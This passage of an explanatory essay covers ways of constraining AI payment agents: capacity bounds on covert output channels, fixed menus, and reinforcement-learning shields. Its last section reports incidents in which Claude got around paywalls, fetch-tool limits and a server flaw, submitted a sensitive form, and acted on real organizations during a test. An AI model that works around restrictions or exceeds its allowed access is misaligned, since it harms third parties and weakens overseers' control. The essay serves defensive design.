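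The system now has to store an unapproved total for each recipient. In whole dollars, that total ranges from 0 to 9,999, which fits in 14 bits. An agent could still send $9,000 on the last day of one month and another $9,000 on the first day of the next. A rolling 30-day window prevents this but requires a separate total for each day, or 420 bits per recipient. For 1,000 recipients, that is about 52 kilobytes, which is trivial for a database.

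Tracking payment totals would be hard for a finite automaton that lists every state, because even with monthly totals, 1,000 recipients have 10,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. The company should let ordinary software keep the totals and decide whether A is "yes", so the mask needs only the answer. If several agents make payments, they have to share the totals, and the software has to reserve each amount before it checks the next order. Otherwise two agents could check the same total at once and both have their orders approved.

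*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) defines a *safety* rule as one whose every violation is certain after some finite number of steps. This definition helps identify which history rules a system can enforce in this way. The running-total rule qualifies because a violation is certain as soon as a payment breaks the rule. "Every invoice is eventually paid" doesn't qualify, because an unpaid invoice might always be paid later.

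Even with the running total, an agent could send out almost $10 million by spreading unapproved payments over 1,000 known recipients. A limit on the company's total unapproved spending would reduce this, but it would also hold up ordinary bills in a busy month. Still, the company now knows the most it can lose without a signature, whereas the original rule set no maximum.

### Counting the remaining freedom

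Designers can measure how much an output could communicate by counting the possible outputs. A choice among n outputs carries at most log₂ n *bits*, where one bit is the answer to one yes/no question. The table lists this limit for several parts of the payment system.

| Part of the output | Possibilities | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| The three fields | 5 | 2.3 |
| The minute within an hour when the order goes out | 60 | 5.9 |
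| An optional space in each of the order's 12 gaps | 4,096 | 12 |
| The sequence of ten different payments in a batch | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| A 100-character memo with 64 possible symbols | 64¹⁰⁰ | 600 |

The bound depends only on the number of valid outputs, so it holds however clever the optimizer is. The leaked bits add up across orders, but leaking a 128-bit secret key through the three fields would take at least 56 orders, while a single memo has room for four such keys. Free reasoning has far more room, since 200 tokens from a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's can carry about 3,100 bits.

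Most of these bits have nothing to do with the payment. The space characters alone could carry five times as many bits as the fields, although they have no meaning in JSON. Counting bits therefore helps designers find channels that a reader of the schema would easily miss.

### Fixed menus and canonical forms

A *fixed menu* replaces free text with a short list. If the agent picks one of 16 standard memos, the memo's capacity falls from 600 bits to 4. If software writes the memo from the invoice number, the capacity falls to zero. But no standard memo will explain an unusual payment, so the menu is incomplete in the same sense as a grammar that blocks good programs.

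An agent that reads private data and can visit any web address might leak the data by including it in the address. According to Anthropic's *web fetch tool* documentation, Claude may therefore visit only addresses that the user provided or that came from earlier searches and fetches. The software developer Willison (2025) considers this the tool's most protective policy because common attacks rely on the model composing an address itself.

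Willison also points out that many applications paste untrusted material into the user's message, so an attacker may be able to add addresses to the menu. Anthropic warns that some risk remains, and suggests that developers worried about leaks cap the number of fetches. The cap limits how many times the agent can choose from the menu, which already limits how much information each choice can convey.

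A *canonical form* is the one text kept when several mean the same thing. For the payment order, this means fixed spacing, a batch sorted by invoice number and a set sending time. Forbidding the other texts with a mask can do harm, as when a grammar without optional spaces ruined a strong model's TOML. Designers can instead let the model write its usual spacing and have ordinary software read the order and rewrite it in the canonical form, so that the model's spacing never leaves the system.

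### Why a low count doesn't limit harm

Capping the number of bits in an output limits how much it can communicate, but not what it can do. "Pay" or "don't pay" is one bit whether the invoice is for $40 or $4 million, and a wrong answer on the larger invoice could ruin the company. A much longer output can be harmless, such as a 600-bit memo that nobody reads.

Valid outputs can also cause harm in ordinary office work. One case study on Anthropic's alignment blog describes an agent that mislabelled a transcript. A label is a small output, and a wrong one can still fit the schema, but people may rely on it for later decisions. Designers therefore need separate limits on consequences, such as a cap on each payment or a delay during which someone can reverse it.

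### Shielding

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied these problems for sequences of actions. An agent that explores freely will eventually try something harmful. A *shield* is a program that identifies and blocks actions that are unsafe in the current situation, both during and after training. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to an older engineering design in which a dependable controller supervises an unreliable one.

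To judge an action, the shield needs a model of how the environment responds. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates this model automatically and then calculates the risk of every action in every state. In one test environment, an agent has to cross a grid without touching lava, and slippery tiles push it north or south with a probability of 0.1. If a slip from any of three consecutive tiles ended in lava, crossing all three would carry a risk of 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A check on one step at a time would measure a risk of only 10%, so it has the same weakness as a payment rule that applies to each order separately.

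Georgescu and colleagues illustrate the guarantee with a mine pump. The shield must keep the pump on when the water is high, to prevent flooding, and off when there is methane, to prevent an explosion. Under the assumption that high water and methane never occur together, the shield always has a safe action available. It overrides the agent only when the agent's choice would break a requirement or lead to a state from which the shield could no longer meet all the requirements. When neither danger is present, the agent may run the pump or not, for instance depending on the price of electricity.

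Many environments are too unpredictable to guarantee zero violations, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead keep the probability of a violation below a chosen limit. Their shield tracks how far the history has moved towards a violation and how much of the permitted risk is left, called the *violation budget*. It allows an action only if the average budget needed afterwards, in the worst case the model permits, is no more than the current budget.

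Suppose the failure budget is 5%, and an action leads to complete safety half the time and otherwise to a state where even the best continuation fails 8% of the time. The average failure rate is 4%, so the shield allows the action. If the best continuation failed 12% of the time, the average would be 6% and the shield would block the action. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every policy the shield allows is safe in the model, and that the agent can still earn almost all the reward it could have earned safely without the shield.

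An optimizer may still take all the risk its limit allows. If taking risks increases reward, an agent with a 5% limit on violations has a reason to move towards 5%, or 50 violations in 1,000 attempts. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports something similar from experiments with 21 configurations, each run 100 times. The shields made the agents considerably safer overall, but in a simulated aircraft task, the shielded agent got slightly more reward by taking slightly more risk. The shield's model also improved most slowly in that task, so the agent may have been exploiting the model's errors, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

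### When the shield's model is wrong

A shield's guarantee applies only to its model. If the mine has both high water and methane, the pump must run under one requirement and stay off under the other, so the shield's behaviour is undefined.

Smaller errors also matter. Suppose an engineer tries an action 100 times without an accident. The best single estimate of the risk is zero, so a shield built on that estimate would allow the action without limit. But the upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval is 3.6%, and it would still be about 0.04% after 10,000 tries without an accident.

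Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields built on single estimates with shields that assume the worst value within a range. They tested both kinds on two versions of each of three simulated tasks, including Pacman, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. With small and moderate samples, the shields built on single estimates often missed the required level of safety, while their agents often earned high rewards. The worst-case shields, built to be right with 95% confidence, met the required level in every task.

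When data were scarce, caution reduced the agents' reward, and in one version of Pacman the ranges were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each measurement covered only 15 attempts for each of three training runs, so one violation changes a run's safety rate by almost 7 percentage points. The experiments support the theorem but are too small to confirm a precise failure rate.

More data doesn't help if the environment changes after the engineers collect it. Georgescu and colleagues therefore add a checker that pauses the agent when it detects a broken assumption. A repair program then weakens the assumptions to fit what happened. If no shield can meet the requirements under the weaker assumptions, the program weakens the requirements too. In tests on the mine pump and the video game Seaquest, agents with this adaptive shield complied fully and earned close to the maximum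 reward.

The repair keeps the system running, but it also lets a program rewrite the rule. When a mine has both high water and methane, one requirement has to be loosened, and the engineers would presumably want to choose for themselves between risking a flood and risking an explosion. An agent that gains from looser requirements might also learn to cause the events that trigger a repair.

Other researchers try to do without a complete model. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train a network to estimate whether a whole series of steps will end safely. In a simulated city, training was considerably safer than with a shield that checks single steps, and the agents did their tasks equally well. But a trained estimate is a detector, and its errors become the shield's errors. *ProSh* (2025) acknowledges that its formal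 guarantee is only as good as the network that estimates risk, and its theory covers only environments without chance events.

Errors in the model don't always lead to failure. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) found that their shield handled differences between simulation and reality without further training. But they tested it on small grids, where a shield can look ahead along every path. That isn't possible with a company's payments, because there is no complete map of them.

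### Workarounds in practice

Reports from 2026 describe AI agents that looked for another route when they met a restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers cases on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic sorts the cases into four groups, which correspond fairly well to the channels in the payment system:

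- Claude reached data that a website had put behind a fee or an access token. The direct route was closed, and it found another that was open.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. This concerns the component that interprets the output, because a short link and the page it leads to are different addresses.
- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, which also exploits the way a program interprets what it receives.
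- Claude submitted a sensitive form that it should have left alone. Here the website allowed the action, and nobody had removed it from Claude's choices.

Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Its response included suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which removes the option of going online rather than policing it.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a more serious case. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. The task called for hacking and the usual safeguards against it were off, so this rate doesn't show how often the model would do this in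 ordinary use. But the task didn't require internet access, and the institute no longer enables it by default.

These incidents are evidence that capable agents use freedom that designers leave open by accident. They don't count against the guarantees of masks or proofs, because none of the systems involved was correct by construction for the rule that people cared about. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, gives similar evidence from evaluations run inside the company's *sandbox*, a closed environment for testing. Reviewers found that models had used mistakes in the sandbox's configuration, though without compromising any outside system. They found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach outside resources. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks an apparent escape attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts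 a person.
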